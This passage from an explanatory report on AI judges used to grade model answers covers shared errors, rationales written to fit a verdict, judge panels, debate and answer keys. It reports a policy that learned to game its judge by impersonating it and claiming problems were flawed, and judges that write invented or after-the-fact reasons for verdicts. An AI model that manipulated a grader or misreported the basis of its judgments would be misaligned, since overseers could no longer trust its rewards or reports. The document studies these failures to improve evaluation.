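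Rejections are often easier to check, if the judge explains them well. In the problem about Randy's pictures, the policy correctly gets 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31. If the judge writes only that the correct answer is 41 and the response gives 31, a reader has to solve the problem to check the verdict. The reader only has to add three numbers if the judge writes that 5, 8 and 28 are right but add up to 41. This explanation also shows that the policy set up the problem correctly and made its mistake in the final addition, which is useful to anyone trying to improve it.

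A rationale can also help a reader notice when the judge has rejected a correct answer. Suppose the policy answers 41, but the judge calculates Quincy's pictures as 20 more than Randy's instead of 20 more than Peter's. The judge gets 5, 8 and 25, for a total of 38, and marks the policy's answer wrong. The reader can't locate the mistake from the total alone. If the judge shows its working, the reader can compare its numbers with the policy's 5, 8 and 28, see that they differ only for Quincy, and check the sentence in the problem about Quincy's pictures.

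Written reasons can add a lot to the verdict. In the example with shared errors, the judge rejects 312 answers, of which 192 are wrong and 120 are right. A reader who knows only that the judge's answer differs from the one it is grading can give each rejected answer a 62% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that the judge names a faulty step every time, that the fault is real in 150 of the wrong answers and in none of the right ones, and that the reader can always tell whether it is real. The reader then knows that those 150 answers are wrong. Of the other 162, 120 (74%) are right, so the reader has reason to lean towards overturning the judge on those.

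Even when AI judges pick the right answer, they don't always seem to name the fault in the other one. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a correct answer to each question and a second version with one planted error. Seven general-purpose models chose between the two and briefly explained their choice. For correct verdicts on a set of hard pairs, another model checked whether the explanation identified the relevant error or criterion, or only restated the verdict. The share that identified the error or criterion ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The margins of error are very wide (11% to 78% for Gemini 2.5 Flash), so these figures can't be used to rank the judges.

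When the judge writes out its solution, a developer can also see that it re-solved the problem, which a bare score doesn't show. This helps even if nobody reads most of the rationales. Verdicts alone hide shared errors completely, because the policy and the judge agree, but a written solution shows the mistake. A developer who finds one rationale that subtracts small kiwis can search thousands of others for the same step, even when the judge comes from the policy's own family.

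### Readers faced with plausible reasons

The value of written reasons depends on readers checking them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested how plausible reasons affect models that read them. Fourteen models that can read images judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, without an answer key. Each answer appeared once by itself and once with a supporting explanation of 80 to 100 words. These explanations were supplied with the answers rather than written by the judges to justify their verdicts.

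The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when no explanation was given, 29.7% with a plain justification, and 28.6% with step-by-step reasoning. Arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, from flattery to threats, were no better than the plain justification at getting wrong answers accepted. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led it to accept the answer 36% to 39% of the time. Vague text with no bearing on the question reversed only 10% of those verdicts, so the judges were responding to what the explanations contained.

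With a plain justification, the judges also rejected fewer right answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%). They became more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell right from wrong showed no clear change. Calculated from these averages, the likelihood ratio of an acceptance falls from 1.33 to 1.24. The ratio of a rejection falls from 0.55 to 0.42, so rejections became stronger evidence against an answer. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice these changes.

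The effect was largest on average in the open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Even on 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Telling judges to work out their own answer first raised rejection of wrong answers by about 13% relative to the score with explanations alone. The judges could reply only with a letter, so they did not commit to their own answer in writing, and the instruction helped much less than written re-solving did in Zhou's experiments with school mathematics.

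A re-solving judge risks repeating the policy's explanation in its own solution. It is then, in Goldman's terms, a follower who can recite the guru's reasons. A person who reads both the policy's answer and the judge's rationale may mistake the repeated argument for two separate ones.

People's responses to explanations seem to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used an AI's predictions to help them answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw either a probability or an explanation written by an expert or a language model.

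| What participants saw | Agreed with right predictions (%) | Recovered from wrong predictions (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Prediction and probability | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Expert explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its predictions did worse than they would have by copying every one, while those who also read the language model's explanations did 12.5 points better than the AI. This is the most encouraging result for written reasons, because the explanations helped people both accept right answers and catch wrong ones, though readers still failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

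*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that when people answered objective questions with a language model's help, explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones.

One likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, while checking a factual claim usually takes outside information, which a source can provide. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, a judge's rationale should help people on a problem like the one about Randy's pictures, but mostly give them misplaced confidence on a point of specialist knowledge. Neither experiment used a judge's rationale; in both, the explanation supported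 an answer from a single AI. Someone who reads a judge's rationale also knows that two models agree, and may trust the text more for that reason.

### Reasons written to fit a verdict

The judge may also have settled on its verdict first and found reasons afterwards, in which case the reasons don't show how it reached the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for this by changing something that should not affect the verdict. They gave five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people compared 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

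The usual labels attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older, traditional program. In the label-swap test, Tapwal and colleagues exchanged the labels. In the placebo test, they attached badges that looked credible but carried no information. They also showed judges the swapped labels, took a verdict, and then revealed the usual labels to see whether the verdict changed.

The study compared three protocols. The baseline prompt asks for a verdict followed by a brief explanation, so the explanation is written too late to have produced the verdict. The second prompt tells the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, has the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations. It then locks the notes and has the judge score and rank the summaries from the notes alone. The ranges below cover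 the five judges.

| Result | Baseline (%) | Criteria (%) | Locked notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the pair a tie, no labels | 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Chose summary 1, no labels | 46–55 | 10–21 | 3–9 |
| Chose summary 1, usual labels | 75–100 | 66–92 | 4–9 |
| Chose summary 1, swapped labels | 75–100 | 65–90 | 4–9 |
| Chose summary 1, placebo badges | 23–100 | 13–88 | 4–10 |
| Changed verdict when the usual labels replaced the swapped ones | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |

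Labels changed the verdicts under the first two protocols, though their presence seems to have mattered more than their content. A judge that favoured language models would have switched to summary 2 when the labels were swapped, but the judges mostly stayed with summary 1. The appendix nevertheless describes these choices as following the misleading labels, although the paper's own measure of movement towards the label is close to zero for the baseline. On either reading, an explanation that attributes such a verdict to the summary's accuracy or fluency omits the effect of the labels.

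The direct measurements of the explanations are harder to interpret. For cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations written with and without labels. By their formula, a distance of 0.75 corresponds to a similarity of −0.5, which would make the two texts almost opposite in meaning. That is hard to believe of two short comments on the same summaries. They also scored whether explanations leaned towards the wording suggested by the labels, with 0.5 meaning no lean either way. The highest score was about 0.43.

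Tapwal and colleagues got clearer results when they padded one summary with redundant text. Verdicts moved towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline and 9 to 14 under the criteria prompt. The explanations echoed the padding, for instance by praising it as detail, in 30% to 55% of baseline cases and 48% to 70% with criteria. Asking for reasoning along set criteria therefore made these judges easier to sway. With locked notes, verdicts moved by at most 2 points and 15% to 26% of explanations echoed the padding. However, a judge may prefer the longer summary because it mistakes length for detail. If its explanation praises the detail, it has accurately recorded a bad reason, so the padding test is better evidence of poor arguments than of false records.

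Judges that used locked notes called nearly every pair a tie even without labels. Ties were correct for these pairs, but they left few verdicts for a label to change, which may be partly why locked notes look like a strong remedy. The protocol might do less well on pairs that differ in quality. The study covers only small prompted judges and summaries, and reports no margins of error.

A re-solving judge can write reasons to fit a verdict even when it isn't given a label. Once its own answer differs from the policy's, it has in effect rejected the policy's answer. If its instructions then call for an assessment of the policy's reasoning, as RM-R1's do, it writes that assessment with the verdict already settled. Suppose the policy correctly answers 190 for Oliver's kiwis, but the judge makes an addition error and gets 180. The policy's solution has no fault, but the judge might still write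 that the response fails to justify doubling Friday's number. Judges trained partly on texts written to justify a known label, as RM-R1 was, have been trained to write reasons in this way.

Researchers could look for invented faults in the judge's rationales for marking correct answers wrong. If a person has confirmed that the solutions contain no mistakes, any fault the judge names is invented, and researchers can easily count the share of rationales that name one.

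Researchers could also change only the last line of a correct solution that the judge has passed, for example from 190 to 195. A judge that reads the steps should identify the last line as the error. If it now objects to an earlier step that it had accepted, such as the doubling, the changed answer caused the objection. They could do the reverse by keeping the correct answer and adding errors to the steps. For example, a solution might state that 44 + 58 = 112 and that 112 + 88 = 190, two mistakes that cancel out. A judge that relies on the final answer matching its own will pass this solution, and may even praise its arithmetic.

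The most direct test is to edit the judge's own solution. Researchers would stop the judge once it has written 190, replace the working and result with the version that reaches 185, and let it continue. If the verdict on an unchanged response flips, the written solution drove the verdict, and the rationale is accurate in that respect. If the judge also reports a new fault in the response, it wrote that fault to fit the new verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have reached it some other way, though a judge that reasons at length might notice the altered working and redo the sum.

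## Ways to get a more independent check

Before trying to make a judge more independent, a developer can measure how independent it already is, using questions that have an answer key. These questions should resemble the ones the judge will later grade without a key. For each question, the developer records the policy's answer, the judge's verdict on that answer, and the judge's blind answer, which it gives after seeing only the question.

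These records give two rates. The shared-error rate is the share of the policy's wrong answers that match the judge's blind answer, which is *e* × *m* in the earlier notation. The false acceptance rate on shared errors is the share of those matching answers that the judge accepts. It is 100% for a judge that only re-solves the problem, and lower for one that detects some of its own mistakes when reading the policy's steps.

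### Two judges and 200 questions

Suppose a policy answers 200 questions and gets 140 right and 60 wrong. The developer tests one judge from the policy's family and one from another family, and each solves 70% of the questions on its own. In this invented example, the judges treat the 60 wrong answers as follows:

| Judge's blind answer | Same family | Of these, passed | Other family | Of these, passed |
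|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong, same as the policy's | 22 | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Wrong, different from the policy's | 14 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 27 | 60 | 18 |

The same-family judge shares 22 of the 60 errors (37%), and the other judge shares 12 (20%). Each judge accepts nearly all the errors it shares, and overall they accept 45% and 30% of the wrong answers. If they also accept 122 and 118 of the 140 right answers, the same-family judge is 1.9 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, and the other judge is 2.8 times as likely.

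In the table, if the same-family judge solved each question blind and passed only answers that matched its own, it would pass 22 wrong answers, down from 27. This would remove the influence of the policy's answer, as in Zhou's experiments, but most of the errors would remain. Switching to the other family without changing the grading would reduce the number to 18, and doing both would reduce it to 12. Blind comparison would also make the judges reject more right answers, with the same-family judge passing only 116 of the 140 and the other-family judge 110.

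With only 60 wrong answers, the 95% margins are wide. The shared-error rate could be from 26% to 49% for the same-family judge and from 12% to 32% for the other. The ranges for false acceptance, 33% to 58% and 20% to 43%, also overlap. But both judges graded the same answers, so the developer can compare them on just the answers where they disagreed. Suppose the same-family judge alone accepted 13 wrong answers and the other judge alone accepted 4. If the two were equally lenient, a split at least that uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the evidence for switching is only suggestive. If a policy got 95% of its answers right, 200 questions would yield only ten wrong answers, and the developer would need far more questions.

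In *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result in AI Code Review* (2026), a second model rechecked 40 decisions and agreed with every one. According to the paper, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 7%, since at that rate 40 agreements in a row would happen roughly one time in twenty. The paper also does not call the recheck verification, because two models can make the same error.

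### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from several model families might cancel out the errors specific to each judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

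To express how much the panel's votes were worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics, the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, and as one if their errors always coincide. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, about 2.6.

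Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task of choosing the better explanation for an event, and on RewardBench. The fourth column gives the accuracy a majority vote would reach if the judges had the same error rates but voted independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy (%) | If independent (%) | Best single judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 71.8 |
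| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7 | 91.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 88.7 | 96.3 | 91.2 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 99.5 | 95.5 |

The best single judge matched or beat the panel every time. But identifying that judge requires an answer key, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for a developer who would otherwise pick a judge at random. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped, and the best of the stable methods closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

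Using judges from different model families did little to make their errors independent. The correlation between judges' errors was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. The drop from nine judges to seven explains only part of this, because seven judges with the original correlation would have counted as 2.09 votes. The errors of the best judges from each family were therefore more correlated than those of the full panel.

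When Kohli asked the nine models to think step by step before answering, the correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors. These were prompted models on one task, so a judge trained to reason with reinforcement learning might behave differently, but written reasoning alone clearly does not make judges independent.

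People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings that both models adopted. However, the panel still counted as only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli also estimated that differences in difficulty explained just 7% of the shortfall on the main set. This estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, but the questions that are hard for every model may not be the ones people disagree about, so Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could account for more of the correlation than 7%.

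Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes*, found a similar limit on a much longer task, reviewing research papers. Up to eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' did, but all eight models together were only as good as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors, and their pooled reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

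The researchers then took the models through the later stages of reviewing, where authors reply and reviewers discuss the paper. The models changed their scores together and kept their shared errors. Mueller and colleagues tried six remedies, such as using more varied models, pointing out the missed weaknesses, and discouraging conformity. No remedy both made the judgments independent again and improved the panel's scores.

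In a separate experiment, nine models decided whether to accept or reject papers. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), all nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of this difference arises because the conferences had made their decisions after reading those same human reviews. The whole study measures agreement with people, who are often wrong about papers too.

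### A judge that writes nothing

If model families are too alike, a judge with a different design might do better. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model reads a question with a fixed list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. The researchers compared the two with three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. The tasks included marking chemistry answers, scoring learners' essays and rating chatbot replies.

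The two kinds of judge often made the same mistakes. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three developers made these errors too.

Decision models do not write out a solution, so written re-solving can't be the only source of shared errors. Another possible source is a common origin, at least for the Decider, which its developers built by further training a Qwen model. The rating instructions may also be a source. On six of the seven sets that used graded scales, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings on average than people did, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that unstated rating conventions could explain this. If human raters forgive small slips in a learner's essay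 but the written criteria never mention this, every judge that follows the criteria will be too strict, and changing the judge won't help because the instruction will still be missing.

The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which the decision model keeps the verdicts it is confident about and sends the rest to a language model. The best cascade with the inexpensive models beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the confidence cutoff. A second judge can correct the first one's mistakes only when it gets those items right itself, and the language models seldom did. Cascades did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much to run as the decision models.

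### Checking steps without re-solving

A judge that checks the policy's steps doesn't need its own final answer, so it avoids the risk of accepting a wrong answer because its own answer matches. But it can still misread the problem in the same way as the policy. A judge that would subtract Oliver's five small kiwis will probably approve the step where the policy subtracts them. However, it has to decide whether that step is correct, which gives it a chance to notice that the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count.

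One option is to instruct the judge to check the solution without solving the problem again. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for the ordinary judges it uses as a comparison. Their prompt calls for step-by-step inspection, with the instruction "do not re-solve unless a single local derivation is trivially needed", and suggests checks such as substituting a proposed root back into an equation. However, the prompt also calls for private reasoning before the public verification, so a judge could solve the problem there and still appear to follow the instruction in the text that people read.

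The verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained lists what to check before it checks anything, then goes through the list and gives a verdict. One version works forward from the problem to the answer, and the other works backward from the answer to what would have to be true for it to be correct. Working backward could help with the kiwi problem, because the verifier looks for what in the problem justifies subtracting five.

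The researchers had each judge pick the best of 128 solutions by a Qwen2.5 model. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge picked a correct solution 72.4% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the verifier trained from it. On problems from China's university entrance exam, the figures were 51.9% and 57.4%.

These gains don't show whether telling a judge not to re-solve changes what it computes, because the two judges differ in training, prompts and access to a Python interpreter. The ablations vary the direction of checking, the training stages and the interpreter, but not the instruction against re-solving. As with RM-R1, the training reward depends only on the verdict, so the verifier may also have learned to solve problems without writing out the solutions.

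A developer could test the instruction with the table for 200 questions. If the instruction works, the judge should pass fewer of the errors it shares with the policy. If the judge still passes 20 of 22, it has either kept solving the problem or approved the same faulty step. The developer might be able to tell which by reading the judge's private reasoning, where available.

Restricting what the judge can see is a stronger safeguard than giving it an instruction. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) describes a system for calculations in theoretical physics that records every assumption, derivation and computation as a separate entry in a ledger, along with the earlier entries it relies on. When the main model calls a verifier to check an entry, the verifier sees only that entry and the ones it relies on, so the rest of the argument and the final answer can't influence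 it.

This verifier does re-solve, though on a smaller scale. It is told to restate the claim, check whether the listed entries support it, and then derive the result another way if possible or test it on special cases. A different derivation helps catch a faulty method, but it helps less with a misreading that both derivations share. The ledger can help expose a misreading because the main model must record how it interprets the problem before it derives anything. A decision to exclude small kiwis would ideally appear there as an assumption that a person could reject in seconds.

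The system's weak point is that the main model chooses which steps get this narrow check, and it may skip a step it is confident in. A second verifier reads the whole ledger before releasing the answer, which covers the skipped steps but lets the full argument influence the check again. Morgensztern and colleagues say the separation reduces the risk that a reviewer will reproduce the solver's reasoning, but acknowledge that it is not perfect.

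### Debate

A critic can also direct a judge's attention to doubtful steps. In debate training, one player writes a solution, a second argues that it is wrong, and the judge decides after reading both. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy learned to play both roles. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training.

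The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. Neither reward used the answer key, which served only to measure results and to train a third policy for comparison.

| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

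Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the key. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising, while with a critic it stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so preventing this decline matters more than the 2-point gain.

However, debate seems to have worked mainly by preventing manipulation. The policy trained with the judge alone learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and was doing so in about 90% of cases before training was a third complete. Its solutions also used authoritative language and claimed that problems were flawed. Kenton and colleagues did not measure how many of the remaining wrong answers matched the judge's own, so the study doesn't show whether debate reduces shared errors.

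In a debate, the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution, so it has an incentive to question a step it would have taken itself. If the policy subtracts the small kiwis out of habit but can detect the mistake when it looks for one, debate should expose it. But the solver and critic are the same model, and the judge comes from the same developer's line of models. If none of them can detect the error in the subtraction, the critic has no valid objection to make.

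The critic can also mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues made the debates more balanced by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, but such limits also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. When they tried to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, it learned slowly.

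The study also offers indirect evidence about re-solving. In one experiment, the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Its verdicts were less reliable than the normal judge's with the same critic. Adding a round in which the solver answered the critic brought the policy's accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. So the judge's own reasoning had been useful, although the restriction limited its ability to check steps as well as to solve problems.

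Kenton and colleagues add that if the verdict concerns only the final answer, a judge may have to re-solve the problem regardless of what its instructions say about steps. A flawed derivation can still reach the right answer, so a judge that finds a flaw can't rely on the policy's working and has to derive the answer itself to decide whether to accept it. Judges would need to do this less if the verdict covered the whole solution.

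### Checks outside the model

A human-written answer key removes both the pull of the policy's answer and the effect of a shared base model, to the extent that the key is correct. In *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much prompted judges depend on such a key. They collected 1,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had twelve judges mark the answers with and without the key. Without it, accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points for eleven of the judges. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%. The twelfth judge, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, did worse than guessing with or without the key.

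Grading against an answer key still takes some judgment. A widely used program that compares answers by fixed rules agreed with human markers on only 67% of the same answers. It did best on numbers, at 86%, and worst on answers in words, at 52%. Language models given the key did much better, but they could still reject a correct formula because it looked different from the reference, or a correct list because its items were in a different order.

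When there is no answer key, a program can sometimes do part of the checking. When Zhang and colleagues let their verifier run Python, its success rate at picking a correct solution from 128 rose from 77.4% to 79.0% on MATH500 and from 55.1% to 57.4% on the entrance exam problems. Running Python removes arithmetic errors, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, but it can't correct a misreading, because the judge writes the program. A judge that misunderstands Oliver's problem will have Python compute 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 and get 185.

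The result of an outside check should also affect the score directly, not through the judge's overall impression. *PaperAnchor* (2026) describes language models reviewing papers that contained planted wrong numbers. The reviews quoted these numbers, but five wrong numbers together lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. A policy trained on such a score would learn little about getting numbers right, even though the reviewer had found the mistakes. The paper's remedy is to recompute the numbers separately.

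Proof checkers provide the most independent check. In Lean, a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The checker shares no training data with the policy, and the fluency of an argument doesn't affect its result. Morgensztern and colleagues describe a recent case from physics, in which researchers used language models to help write a formal construction of a simple quantum field theory, the massive Gaussian free field in four dimensions. The researchers proved in Lean that it satisfies a standard set of axioms for such theories, and their proof adds no unproven assumptions.

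The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what someone meant. Lean would accept a proof that 44 + 58 + 88 − 5 = 185, which is true. The mistake about the kiwis happens earlier, when someone turns the story into an equation. If a language model writes the formal statement and a related model checks it against the original question, both can misread the question in the same way, and a correct proof will then answer the wrong question. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the original question, which usually takes much less work than checking the proof. But many tasks, such as writing study notes, have no formal statement to compare.

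### How far a judge can stretch a set of labels

Answer keys are expensive, so developers would like to label a few answers by hand, let a judge grade the rest, and use the labels to correct for the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes one way to do this. The method uses a small labelled sample to estimate how often the judge passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. It then uses these estimates in a statistical test of the model's performance on a much larger unlabelled set.

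The saving depends on how closely verdicts match whether answers are right. If ρ is the correlation between the two, and a developer estimating a policy's accuracy can get unlimited free verdicts, the best weighting of labels and verdicts reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction ρ². In the example with 200 questions, ρ is 0.44 for the same-family judge and 0.53 for the other, so they save about 20% and 28% of the labels. Combined with verdicts, the 200 labels give the same precision as about 250 labels alone for the same-family judge and 280 for the other.

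Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A short calculation shows where a half can come from. Let the policy be right with probability *a*, above one half, and let the judge's verdicts be right equally often. On a question with two options, a re-solving judge's verdict is right exactly when its own solution is, so this describes a judge as good as the policy. Such a judge is most useful when all its mistakes are false rejections, so that every answer it passes is right. Even then,

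$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2a}$$

which is 0.29 for a policy that is right 70% of the time and 0.44 for one that is right 90% of the time. It approaches one half as the policy becomes perfect but never gets there. If the judge's mistakes are all false acceptances instead, it passes everything and saves nothing. Shared errors move a judge towards that end.

When Dorner and colleagues tried such corrections on real models, they reduced the number of labels needed by less than the limit allows. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is better than the policy, so evaluating an older or smaller policy may take far fewer labels. But developers most want help evaluating new models, which may be better than every available judge and therefore subject to the limit.

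The labels also go out of date. A correction assumes that the judge passes wrong answers as often in the large set as in the labelled sample. Training on the judge's verdicts breaks that assumption, so the developer has to keep labelling the policy's new answers throughout training.
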